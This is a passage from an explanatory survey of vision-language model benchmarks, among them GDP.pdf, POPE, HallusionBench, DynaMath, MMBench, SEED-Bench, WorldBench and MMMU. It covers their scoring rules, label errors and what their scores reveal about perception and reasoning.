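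ANLS would be a poor scorer for such items because a list that includes one disqualified company would still closely match the right list. Garre and colleagues have experts write a rubric of yes/no criteria for each answer. A language model grades each criterion separately, and an item passes only if the answer meets them all. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best strict pass rate in July 2026, at 30.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol now leads the leaderboard on Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* page with 35%. Gemini 4 Neon leads a separate run, Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, with 33.4%. With only 100 items, the interval around such a score can extend up to 9 points either way, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

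The strict rule that an answer must meet every criterion greatly lowers scores. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 27.6% of items on Surge AI's leaderboard, yet it met 85.4% of the criteria in Anthropic's own run. The two runs used different judges, but the rule accounts for much of the difference. If an item had 11 criteria and a model had an independent 85.4% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 11 only about 18% of the time (0.854¹¹ ≈ 0.18). A long answer made of many separate facts can therefore fail as easily as a long chain of inferences.

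In one graded example published by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, are associated with mutations in a certain gene. Its answer met 10 of the 11 criteria, including those on symptoms and inheritance, but failed the item because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype. This looks more like an error in medical classification than an error in multi-step reasoning.

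Garre and colleagues could not cleanly classify most of the failures as errors of either perception or reasoning. In an insurance item about a crash with a motor home that someone lives in, the models read the main coverage clause correctly but granted coverage because they did not check for exclusions. A person used to reading policies would have checked.

### Multimodal Knowledge Agent: from reading files to producing them

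Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark goes further by requiring finished work. It has 200 private tasks from ten industries, according to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (November 2026). A model receives files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and must produce a slide deck, spreadsheet, report or marked-up image. It has up to 250 turns, in which it can run code, search the web and view images.

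Experts wrote about 70 weighted criteria per task and divided them into two groups. "Regression" criteria are basic checks that models should pass, and "Climb" criteria are harder ones meant to separate strong models. The headline score counts only the second group:

score = weight of the Climb criteria met / weight of all Climb criteria

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. The score gives partial credit but leaves out the easier criteria, so it is not comparable with a strict pass rate on GDP.pdf. A score of 57% also does not mean that the model completed 57% of the tasks.

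A missing 43% could come from several sources. A model working from an engineering schematic may misread a symbol, not know an industry convention, choose the wrong tool, draw a wrong inference from correct readings, or present correct results in a badly made spreadsheet. Any of these errors can make it fail criteria, and the total score does not show which errors it made. The type of output file seems to matter too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks first on tasks that end in a text file but in none of the ten industries, and no model exceeds 52% on text files or Word documents. Those tasks may differ from the others in more than their format.

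Models also score low on professional work that depends much less on vision. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) applies the same strict grading to 70 workplace requests about spreadsheets, where the model can read the cells directly with software. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passes 38.3% of attempts, only slightly more than the best result on GDP.pdf.

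## How are hallucination and robustness tested?

A vision-language model hallucinates when it reports something that is not in the image, such as a dog in a photograph of an empty street. In the extreme case, it describes an image that nobody supplied. An ordinary accuracy score mixes these errors with all the others, so researchers have built separate tests for them. To test robustness, researchers change an item slightly, for example by blurring the picture or rewording the question, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

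### CHAIR: counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, which comes in two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = mentioned objects that are not in the image / all mentioned objects

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one such object / all captions

For example, one model described a woman sitting on a bench and talking on a cell phone, but the photograph had no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is absent, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. Under CHAIRₛ, the whole caption counts as hallucinated.

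Scoring requires a record of what each picture contains, so Rohrbach and colleagues used COCO, a collection of photographs in which people had marked 80 kinds of object. The scorer converts synonyms to COCO's names (a "player" becomes a "person") and counts an object as present if either the markings or the human-written captions include it. It ignores everything outside the 80 kinds, so a model isn't penalized for mentioning a ladder that isn't in the picture.

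Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from 2018 models contained an invented object. The usual caption metrics often missed these errors because they reward similarity to human captions. On one metric, a caption with an invented bench scored 0.87, while a correct caption without it scored 0.54. Some invented objects came from language priors. One model added a fork to its caption of a plate of broccoli, and "fork" was also the top guess of a language model given only the preceding words.

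CHAIR scores depend heavily on how the researcher words the request for a caption. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the same models two similar instructions. LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ was 10.5% when they asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description", which produced longer captions. Short captions help a model's score because CHAIR does not penalize omissions. InstructBLIP, which had the lowest rates, averaged fewer than nine words per caption. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, with a fixed instruction and a 512-token limit, which makes the comparison fairer but still allows a model to score well by mentioning few objects.

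### POPE: asking about absent objects

Li and colleagues proposed yes/no questions instead of captions. Their benchmark, POPE, uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the objects are in the picture and three are not. POPE has three versions, which differ only in how the software picks the absent objects:

- **Random:** any objects that are not in the picture.
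- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this picture.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with those in the picture, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop.

The adversarial version is the hardest because models tend to report absent objects that usually appear with the ones in the image. InstructBLIP's published scores imply that it wrongly answered "yes" for about 16% of the absent objects in the random version and 45% in the adversarial one. It recognized the objects that were present equally well in both.

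POPE's main metric is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions about objects in the image that it answers with "yes".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers "yes" to every question in POPE has an accuracy of 50%, because each version has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". Its precision is also 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions.

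A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 67% without any ability to see. Tossing a coin gives about 50%, and always answering "no" gives 0%, although all three strategies have a chance-corrected accuracy of 0. Li and colleagues also report how often each model answers "yes", which reveals a bias toward that answer. *IllusionBench+* (2025), a test of visual illusions, instead makes "false" the right answer to 57% of its true-or-false questions, so a model that always answers "true" scores only 43%.

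Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. When they worded the question in four ways, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. However, LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in their main results, and its F1 would barely change if it did the same under every wording. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that POPE gives stable scores for models whose answers depend on the image.

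### Label errors and saturation in POPE

POPE takes its reference answers from COCO, including COCO's mistakes. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck the objects in all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and missed people in the background.

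Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth by average F1, while Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. Models that readily answered "yes" had been getting credit for reporting objects that were not there. The scores on the original labels were also close together, with all 17 models between 85.7% and 90.1%.

*DASH* (2025) concludes that POPE is saturated, because models now rarely report absent objects on it and many of the remaining cases are label errors. *SpecLook* (November 2026) supports this with results from a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image. Of those answers, 234 were wrong under the original POPE labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right and 41 concerned ambiguous objects, which leaves 56 real errors, or about a quarter. When so few of the counted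 errors are real, a higher score on the original POPE may only mean closer agreement with COCO's labeling mistakes.

### HallusionBench: the same question about an edited picture

A model can answer a POPE question correctly by guessing what such a scene usually contains. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made such guessing harder by editing pictures so that the right answer changes. One edited map of the United States swaps Delaware and Arizona. The original and the edited copy form a minimal pair, meaning two items that differ in one small detail and have different answers. Other researchers make minimal pairs by changing a real arrangement of objects.

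HallusionBench has 1,129 yes/no questions about 165 original and 181 edited images. Some questions make no sense without a picture, such as whether two orange circles are the same size. Others have answers a model may already know, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. Guan and colleagues also ask this second kind without a picture, and then accept "uncertain" as an answer.

The main metric is question-pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V, the best model in 2023, answered 67.6% of individual questions correctly, but its pair accuracy was 31.4%. On the edited images, it scored 38.4%. GPT-4V recognized and could name the famous optical illusions, but it often gave the textbook answer for altered copies where that answer was wrong.

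Random guessing gave a pair accuracy of 15.6%, and of the 15 models only GPT-4V and Claude 3 (21.8%) beat it. A model can do worse than chance because it fails every minimal pair if it gives the same answer for both pictures. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, answered "yes" far too often.

Guan and colleagues also tried to classify the errors. If a model answers correctly for the original image and repeats that answer for the edited copy, they conclude that it relied on memory instead of the image. If it gets the original wrong, they attribute the error to its vision. By these rules, 22% of GPT-4V's failures came from memory and 46% from vision, and the rest were mixed or unclear. The rule for memory is doubtful, though, because a model that used the image but missed the edit would also repeat its answer.

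### Common-O: what do two scenes share?

*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, November 2025) extended hallucination testing to pairs of scenes. Each of the roughly 10,500 items in its benchmark, Common-O, has two images, each showing three to seven objects. The model must select from a list every object that appears in both images. To avoid contamination, the researchers took new photographs for 45% of the items and generated the images for the rest with a video-game engine.

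An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly the right objects. To check perception, Ross and colleagues also showed the models one image at a time and asked whether it contained one particular object. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often a model would get seven such judgements right if its errors were independent.

| Model | One image, one object | Two images, whole set | Seven independent judgements |
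|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.3% | 35.1% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 35.1% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 70.3% | 24.2% | 9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 77.7% | 14.8% | 17% |
| PerceptionLM 8B | 84.6% | 1.9% | 31% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that models can perceive objects in single images but struggle to reason across scenes. However, the first two columns are not directly comparable. A single-image question concerns one object and has two possible answers, while the candidate lists in their published examples contain seven objects plus the option "No objects are in common". Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL 32B did better on pairs of images than seven independent judgements would predict. Small perception errors could therefore explain these models' low scores without a separate reasoning failure.

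PerceptionLM's results need another explanation. Its developers had not trained it on several images at once, so Ross and colleagues joined the two pictures into one. The model may also have copied its answers from the prompt, which gives "Answer: A, B, C" as a format example. Both PerceptionLM errors shown in the paper are "A, B, C". In general, models trained on multi-image input were about three times as accurate as the others, while training to reason step by step had mixed effects.

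The models included at least one wrong object in 53% of their answers. They also tended to do worse when the shared objects were similar to each other. On Common-O Complex, a harder set with 8 to 16 objects per scene, no model scored above about 1%. Small errors compound, as they do under the strict pass rule on GDP.pdf. At 80% accuracy per object, a model would get all 16 right only 3% of the time.

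Ross and colleagues tested no models from 2026, so the 35% record does not describe today's strongest systems.

### What a robustness test can change

Some robustness tests change the input in ways that should leave the answer the same, and others change it in ways that should alter the answer. If a test of the first kind changes only the picture, a model that ignores the picture will give perfectly stable answers, so stability means little unless the model is also accurate.

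| Change | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | Blur, noise or heavy compression | No |
| Adversarial pixels | Tiny changes calculated to cause an error | No |
| Misleading text | An apple with a label that reads "iPod" | No |
| Rephrased question | "Is A left of B?" becomes "Is B right of A?" | No |
| Changed numbers | A graph has a slope of 3 instead of 2 | Yes |

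**Image corruption** imitates poor cameras, bad lighting and lossy files. Researchers usually apply each type of damage at several strengths and measure how much accuracy falls. Table benchmarks similarly vary how tables are presented. *TableVista* (2026) shows tables as screen captures and simulated photographs, with the question inside the image. *TABVERSE* (2026) keeps the table and question the same but produces three images of the table from different document formats. Since the inference is the same, any difference in a model's score between the three images comes from the presentation.

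**Adversarial pixels** are changes that an attacker calculates for a particular image. Let x be the image, q the question, r the reference answer and δ the change to the pixels. The attacker looks for the δ that solves:

maximize loss(model(x + δ, q), r), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The loss is high when the model gives the reference answer a low probability. The limit ε keeps the change small, often 8 or fewer of the 255 brightness steps, so a person would hardly notice it. Calculating the change normally requires access to the model's weights. To attack a closed model, researchers can calculate the change on an open model and test it on the closed one. A successful attack shows that the model can be fooled deliberately, but is little evidence of how often it fails on ordinary pictures.

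**Misleading text** tests check whether a model relies on a written label when it contradicts the rest of the image. HallusionBench includes a similar test, in which Guan and colleagues edited words and numbers in some of the images. They found that GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 often answered from prior knowledge instead of the edited image. The two tests require different behavior, however. A model should ignore a misleading label on an apple, but it should use an edited number when answering a question about the chart that contains it.

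Rephrasing a question or changing its numbers tests reasoning more directly, because it can show whether a model applies the same method each time. Rotating the answer options also should not affect whether a model gets an item right.

### DynaMath: ten variants of one problem

*DynaMath* (2024) tests models on math problems with images. It generates ten variants of each of 501 seed questions, 5,010 in all. If a seed question shows a line on a graph and asks for its slope, for example, a variant might show a steeper line, so a model that has memorized the original answer will get the variant wrong.

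Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model correctly answers variant j of seed question i, and 0 otherwise. With N = 501 seed questions and M = 10 variants, the two main scores are:

average-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

The average-case score is accuracy over all 5,010 questions. The worst-case score is the share of seed questions for which the model gets all ten variants right.

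Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different worst-case accuracy. If one model solves every variant of 90% of the seed questions and none of the rest, its average and worst-case accuracy are both 90%. If another misses one of the ten variants of every seed question, its average is also 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0% because it is unreliable on every problem type.

A low worst-case score does not prove memorization, though. A model that understands every problem but makes random slips on 10% of the variants would get all ten variants of a question right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The score also falls as the number of variants grows, so it is comparable only between tests that use the same number. To show that a model has memorized the seed questions, researchers would need to find that it does better on them than on new variants of the same difficulty.

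### TableTest: left and right on a tabletop

A model may fail a hard mathematics problem for many reasons. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, used a task that almost any adult can do. Their benchmark, TableTest, contains computer-generated pictures of objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. Its 64 objects give 4,032 two-object pictures. The researchers tested three open models, each of which named the objects with at least 96% accuracy when shown them one at a time.

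They asked about the positions in eight ways. For comparison, they replaced the picture with two sentences that said which object was on the left and which on the right. The table gives the results for the two stronger models on six of the eight tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a statement is true | 86% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
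| Pick a true statement from four | 86% | 93% | 84% | 95% |
| Pick a false statement from four | 44% | 85% | 43% | 86% |
| Say whether A is left or right of B | 98% | 98% | 85% | 100% |
| Name both objects in "The _ is to the left/right of the _" | 26% | 96% | 39% | 88% |
| Fill in "left" or "right" | 74% | 93% | 84% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 looks almost perfect on one task and very poor on another, although both depend on the same fact about the picture. Naming both objects is harder than choosing between left and right. However, both models did much better when given the layout in words, so they mostly interpreted the tasks correctly.

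Changes within a single task are better evidence of instability. When A was on the left, the three models averaged 89% on "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" but only 66% when the question mentioned "right" first. Llama 3.2 did well in both orders, so the drop came from the other two models. InstructBLIP, the weakest model, scored 92% at filling in "left" or "right" when the sentence began with the left-hand object and 12% when it began with the right-hand one. Apparently it wrote "left" almost every time. Its overall score of 52% doesn't show this, just as 50% accuracy on POPE doesn't show whether a model always answers "yes".

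Newer models of similar size can do much better on simple layouts. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored 100% on three sets of synthetic scenes with left, right, above and below relations, and 88% on What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial relations in photographs. The 12-billion-parameter Pixtral did little better than a coin toss on two of the synthetic sets, so size alone does not explain the difference.

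Vision-language models can give contradictory answers about where objects are. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) examines models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families. In 64% to 93% of their errors about left and right or up and down, the models gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. For example, a model might answer that the cup is left of the plate and also that the plate is left of the cup. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often the models fail overall.

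A model might fail because it doesn't locate the objects, or because it locates them but attaches the wrong relation to each. It might also ignore the second object and report which side of the picture the first one is on. If the cup and the plate are both in the left half, it would then answer "left" whether asked where the cup is relative to the plate or where the plate is relative to the cup.

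### How much inference these items require

A POPE question has a reasoning depth of 1, because the model only has to decide whether an object is there. Comparing the sizes of two circles in HallusionBench has a depth of about 2. Common-O requires more judgements, but the model can check each object separately and then list those it found in both scenes, so the depth stays at about 2 even with 16 objects. In TableTest, the model has to recognize one spatial relation and sometimes reverse it. DynaMath's problems can take more steps, but changing their numbers does not lengthen the chain of inferences.

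A model can therefore score high on most of these tests and still be poor at multi-step reasoning. Low scores can be more informative. If a model's answer about two objects depends on which one the question mentions first, the model has not shown a stable inference even at a depth of 1, and a longer solution that uses the relation will contain the same error.

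## What do the broad suites such as MMBench and SEED-Bench cover?

Each test described so far focuses on one ability, such as reading charts or noticing that an object is absent. A broad suite tests many abilities, so a developer gets an overall score and a profile of strengths and weaknesses from a single run. Four of the best-known suites appeared between June and August 2023.

| Suite | Items | Abilities | Source of the items | Format and scoring |
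|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2,374 | 14 | Questions by the researchers, many about images from public datasets | Yes/no pairs, with extra credit for getting both right |
| MMBench (v1.1) | 3,217 | 20 | About 80% from the internet | Two to four options, with every rotation required |
| SEED-Bench | 19,242 | 12 | Mostly language models, working from descriptions of images | Four options, with the most probable one as the answer |
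| MM-Vet | 218 | 6, in 16 combinations | Mostly online images with questions by the researchers | Open answers, with a grade from 0 to 1 |

### MME: paired yes/no questions

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two questions for each of its 1,187 images, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Ten subtasks labeled "perception" test whether a model can identify the existence, number, position and color of objects, read printed text, and recognize film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks. The other four, labeled "cognition", test commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation from Chinese and reading code.

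Each subtask is worth up to 200 points:

subtask score = % of questions answered correctly + % of images with both answers correct

Tossing a coin gives 50 + 25 = 75 points, and always answering "yes" gives 50 + 0 = 50. The second term therefore exposes the bias that POPE's F1 score rewards. mPLUG-Owl got 50% and 0% on both counting and position, the same scores a model would get by always giving the same answer.

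Every subtask counts equally, so 20 images of code carry as much weight as 200 of landmarks, and one unusual score can change a model's rank considerably. GPT-4V came first on cognition but tenth on perception, partly because it scored 0 on celebrities. It probably refused to name real people, since 74% of the questions it refused in another suite were about celebrities, as Liu, Duan and colleagues found in *MMBench* (2023). If it had matched the best celebrity score of any model, GPT-4V would have come second on perception.

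### MMBench and CircularEval

MMBench divides its items into perception and reasoning, then into six groups and 20 abilities with at least 125 items each. Student volunteers collected the questions. Liu and colleagues gave the text alone to several language models and rechecked the items most of them answered correctly, because those items may not require the picture. They also rechecked items that every vision-language model in a small panel got wrong, in case the reference answer was wrong. When a model responds in free text, GPT-4 matches the response to an option. GPT-4 agreed with human readers on 91.5% of about 420 hard-to-parse responses.

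MMBench's main contribution is a scoring rule called CircularEval. The software asks a four-option question four times, shifting the options by one place each time, and counts the question as correct only if the model gets it right all four times. In one example, the question is how many apples are in a picture. The model picks the right answer, "4", in three passes but "1" in another, so it gets no credit.

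A guesser has a 1/4 chance in each pass, so its chance of getting all four right is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or 0.4%. In the earlier formula for a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the chance of a lucky guess among n options falls from 1/n to 1/nⁿ, so the expected accuracy under CircularEval is:

k + (1 − k)/nⁿ

With four options, a model that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest scores 62.5% in one pass and 50.2% under CircularEval, which is close to the share it can actually answer. CircularEval is weaker on MMBench's two-option items, where random guessing still passes 25% of the time. It works best against a preference for one position. With four options, a model that always picks A scores about 25% in one pass but 0% under CircularEval, because the right option is in position A only once per cycle.

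However, rotating the options can't stop consistent guessing. A model that ignores the picture and always chooses the most plausible-sounding option will choose the same one in every pass, and will get full credit whenever that option is correct.

CircularEval also penalizes unstable answers. On the public part of MMBench, GPT-4V fell from 85.1% in one pass to 74.3% under CircularEval. If it had answered some four-option questions reliably and guessed on the rest, its one-pass score would imply that it answered about 80% reliably, and it would have scored about the same under CircularEval. Guessing therefore explains only about half of the drop. The rest must have other causes, such as a preference for certain positions or random errors. A model that errs at random in just 3% of passes would get all four right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The open model InternLM-XComposer2 fell from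 83.8% to 79.1%, about as much as guessing predicts, and so overtook GPT-4V.

By 2024, MMBench scores barely separated the leading models. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj report 84.8% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even on all 3,217 items, the 95% confidence interval for each score would extend 1.2 points either way.

### SEED-Bench: questions by language models

*SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is about six times as large as MMBench because language models wrote most of its text. It covers nine abilities for images and three for videos. For each image, recognition software wrote captions, listed the objects with their positions and attributes, and transcribed any printed text. ChatGPT then wrote four-option questions from these descriptions without seeing the image, and GPT-4 did the same for the reasoning items. Li and colleagues discarded the 5.5% of questions that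 three language models all answered correctly without the picture. People then chose the right option for each remaining question and assigned the question to an ability.

This method tends to produce shallow questions. GPT-4 had only a caption and a list of objects, so it couldn't use details that the software missed. It could still have written questions that linked the listed objects in long chains, but the prompts did not include that instruction. For questions about scenes, the prompt specified questions that people could answer "by having a glimpse over the whole image".

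SEED-Bench doesn't need a parser because it calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and takes the most probable option as the answer. The order of the options and the wording of a response therefore don't matter. But this method requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. In 2023, the best of 18 models scored 53.4%, and language models without the images scored between 26.8% and 28.5%.

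### MM-Vet: combinations of abilities

*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that complicated tasks are combinations of simpler abilities. It labels each question with the abilities it requires: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, language generation and math. In one example, three children stand at a blackboard and the question is what the girl on the right will write. The model has to find the girl, read her problem and calculate the result.

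GPT-4 compares each answer with the reference and gives a grade in steps of 0.1. If an equation has the solutions −1 and −5, an answer with only one of them gets 0.5. GPT-4's grades varied between runs, so Yu and colleagues averaged five runs. The margins they publish, such as the ±0.6 on LLaVA-7B's score of 23.8, cover only this variation. The test has just 218 questions, so the choice of questions adds an uncertainty of up to 6 points either way.

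A successor, *MM-Vet v2* (2024), added questions that mix several images with text. When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 71.8, just ahead of GPT-4o with 71.0.

### How many items test reasoning, and how deeply?

The suites use different names for their reasoning categories. The table's counts for MMBench and MM-Vet are inferred from published scores. For example, every logic score on MMBench's test split corresponds to a whole number of items out of 184.

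| Suite | Category | Items | Share of suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Cognition | 260 | 11% |
| MMBench | Reasoning, all kinds | 1,149 | 36% |
| MMBench | Logic reasoning only | 308 | 10% |
| SEED-Bench | Visual reasoning | About 330 | 2% |
| MM-Vet | Math (it has no reasoning category) | 26 | 12% |

Many of these items require little reasoning. MMBench's reasoning branch includes guessing people's professions from a picture and the question "How many tennis balls are placed on the tennis racket?", although MMBench classifies a question about the number of apples and bananas as perception. More than half of MME's cognition items are commonsense questions, such as whether a down jacket is suitable for cold weather. Fu and colleagues themselves describe these as questions people can answer instantly, without step-by-step reasoning.

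MMBench's logic category has two parts. One covers charts, tables, code and similar images, with questions such as "According to this image, which hobby is liked the least?" The other covers predicting events. One item shows a motorcycle with the question "What will happen next?", and the options include going forward and crashing. SEED-Bench's visual reasoning category includes the question "what can we infer about the situation?", with the options that the people are admiring an engine, having car trouble, having a picnic or washing the car.

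The following reasoning depths are estimates based on these published examples:

| Example | Dependent inferences | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|
| Least popular hobby (MMBench) | Read the values, find the smallest | 2 |
| Motorcycle (MMBench) | Recognize what it is doing, predict the result | 1–2 |
| People and a car (SEED-Bench) | Recognize what they are doing, infer why | 2 |
| Down jacket (MME) | Recognize the jacket, recall its use | 2 |
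| Girl at the blackboard (MM-Vet) | Find the girl, read her problem, calculate | 3 |

A few items may go deeper. For example, 14 MMBench items use images from CLEVR, whose own questions reach a depth of about 5. But those 14 items are 0.4% of the suite, too few to noticeably affect its average.

Most models scored lowest on logic among MMBench's six groups of questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, scored 33% on logic and 63% overall. These low scores are only weak evidence of poor inference, because Liu and colleagues found that models struggled to understand tables and diagrams even in relatively simple cases. High scores also need careful interpretation. Most models did well on SEED-Bench's visual reasoning questions, but Li and colleagues note that they did only slightly better than language models that had no picture.

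### Do the suites measure different things?

Developers often run several suites, which is worthwhile only if each one adds information. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, assume that tests of similar abilities will rank models in a similar order. For a benchmark with m abilities, they define the redundancy of ability i as its average correlation with the others:

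redundancy(i) = (1/(m − 1)) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ correlation(ranking on i, ranking on j)

Among the 50 weakest models on MMBench, the correlation between abilities was above 0.6 for most pairs. It was generally lower among the 50 strongest. Zhang and colleagues think that when a weak model improves, it improves at almost everything, while strong models differ more in what they are good at. Noise could also explain part of the difference, since small random errors change a ranking more when scores are close together. Celebrity recognition overlapped least with MMBench's other abilities, probably because it depends on knowledge.

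They also tested how many items a benchmark needs. On average across 18 benchmarks, a random half of the items was enough to rank models in nearly the same order as the full set, but accurately predicting their actual scores took more than 90%.

Two tests can correlate highly without measuring the same ability, because a good model tends to do well on both. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.66 between its tasks across 45 models, but only 0.09 after correcting for each model's general ability. A low correlation can also mislead. When Zhang and colleagues compared four visual math tests, MathVista correlated least with the others, partly because it included items that had little to do with math. Its correlation with the other tests rose once they removed its general picture questions and those from CLEVR.

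In *UniBench*, Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues (2024) ran nearly 60 models on more than 50 benchmarks with the same software. Their main result was that larger models and more training data improved many abilities but did little for reasoning or for understanding relations between objects. Even the best models had trouble with counting and with recognizing single digits, which much simpler networks can do. However, most of these models match pictures with captions instead of writing answers, so the result may not apply to current models that reason at length.

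### WorldBench: variety in the pictures

Most suites start from a list of abilities. *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a list of 2,000 things that a picture can show, from crabs to shopping-cart pages, and includes one image for each. It favors cluttered scenes over close-ups of single objects. Twelve volunteers compared random samples of images from WorldBench and eight other benchmarks, including MMBench and MMMU, and rated WorldBench's the most varied overall.

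Each image has one four-option question. Annotators tested every question on several frontier models and revised it until at least one model got it wrong. The table gives results from June 2026.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4, high effort | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 62.0% | 55.5% | 46.1% | 50.6% | 34.3% |
| Objects | 60.7% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 57.5% | 33.6% |
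| Scenes | 61.4% | 54.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% | 29.7% |
| Digital world | 71.4% | 67.3% | 59.3% | 58.5% | 38.7% |
| Academics | 64.0% | 60.1% | 57.0% | 61.8% | 36.8% |
| Documents, charts and tables | 73.8% | 64.5% | 58.7% | 57.6% | 39.0% |
| Agents (robots, games, web tasks) | 62.0% | 63.9% | 56.0% | 60.2% | 37.3% |
| Overall | 64.0% | 58.2% | 53.7% | 56.6% | 34.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 64.0%, or a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.52. Scores are low partly by design, because at least one strong model had already failed each question. This selection also puts the models used for it, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a disadvantage against the others. The 15 models tested include none of the leading models of late 2026, such as Gemini 4, so 64% may not be the current limit.

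WorldBench is harder than the 2023 suites, but not because its chains of inference are long. Yin and colleagues wanted natural, intuitive questions and chose not to chain unrelated sub-questions. They report that models often fail at fine perception, such as counting, or draw conclusions without looking closely at the image.

The evidence that WorldBench measures something new is thin. Yin and colleagues compared its scores with those on MMMU, MMT-Bench (another broad suite) and MMStar, a suite designed to exclude items that models can answer without the image. WorldBench had the lowest average correlation with the others, which they take as a sign that it adds a different dimension. But that correlation was still 0.94, and it came from only the handful of models that they ran on their own computers. Those models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and scores on almost any two tests would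 correlate highly across such a group.

### Finding weak abilities and comparing small models

The suites are most useful during development, when a team wants to check with little effort how a change affected a model. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA with the same image encoder and training data but different language models. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna with the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 raised the overall MMBench score from 66.9% to 72.3%. The logic score rose most, from 35.9% to 46.2%, which suggests that the language model had been limiting performance on logic questions.

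MMBench also separates small models well. In its main comparison, open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters scored between 2.3% and 78.1%, while the confidence interval on the test split is only about ±2 points. MiniCPM-V, with 3 billion parameters, came within 2 points of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. A team that only needs a ranking could probably get one from half the items.

Scores for single abilities are less precise. With 184 logic items in the test split, the confidence interval around a score of 46% extends about 7 points either way. A developer can use such a score to spot a large weakness, but would need more items to confirm a small improvement.

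## What do exam-style tests such as MMMU measure?

Exam-style tests measure how well a model solves academic problems that come with an image. Unlike most items in the broad suites, these problems usually require specialist knowledge. For the best-known test, *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) had about 50 university students collect questions in their own subjects from textbooks, college exams and online sources. The test has 11,550 questions in 30 subjects, including accounting, music, clinical medicine and mechanical engineering.

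Yue and colleagues left out law and linguistics because few questions in those subjects have images, and they dropped the easiest tenth of the questions the students had collected. To reduce contamination, they advised the students to choose questions whose answers were printed separately, such as at the back of a textbook. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest have short open answers. The project's website, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, lists 30 types of image. Diagrams (3,184) and tables (2,267) are the most common, and other types include chemical structures (573), sheet music (335) and medical scans (198).

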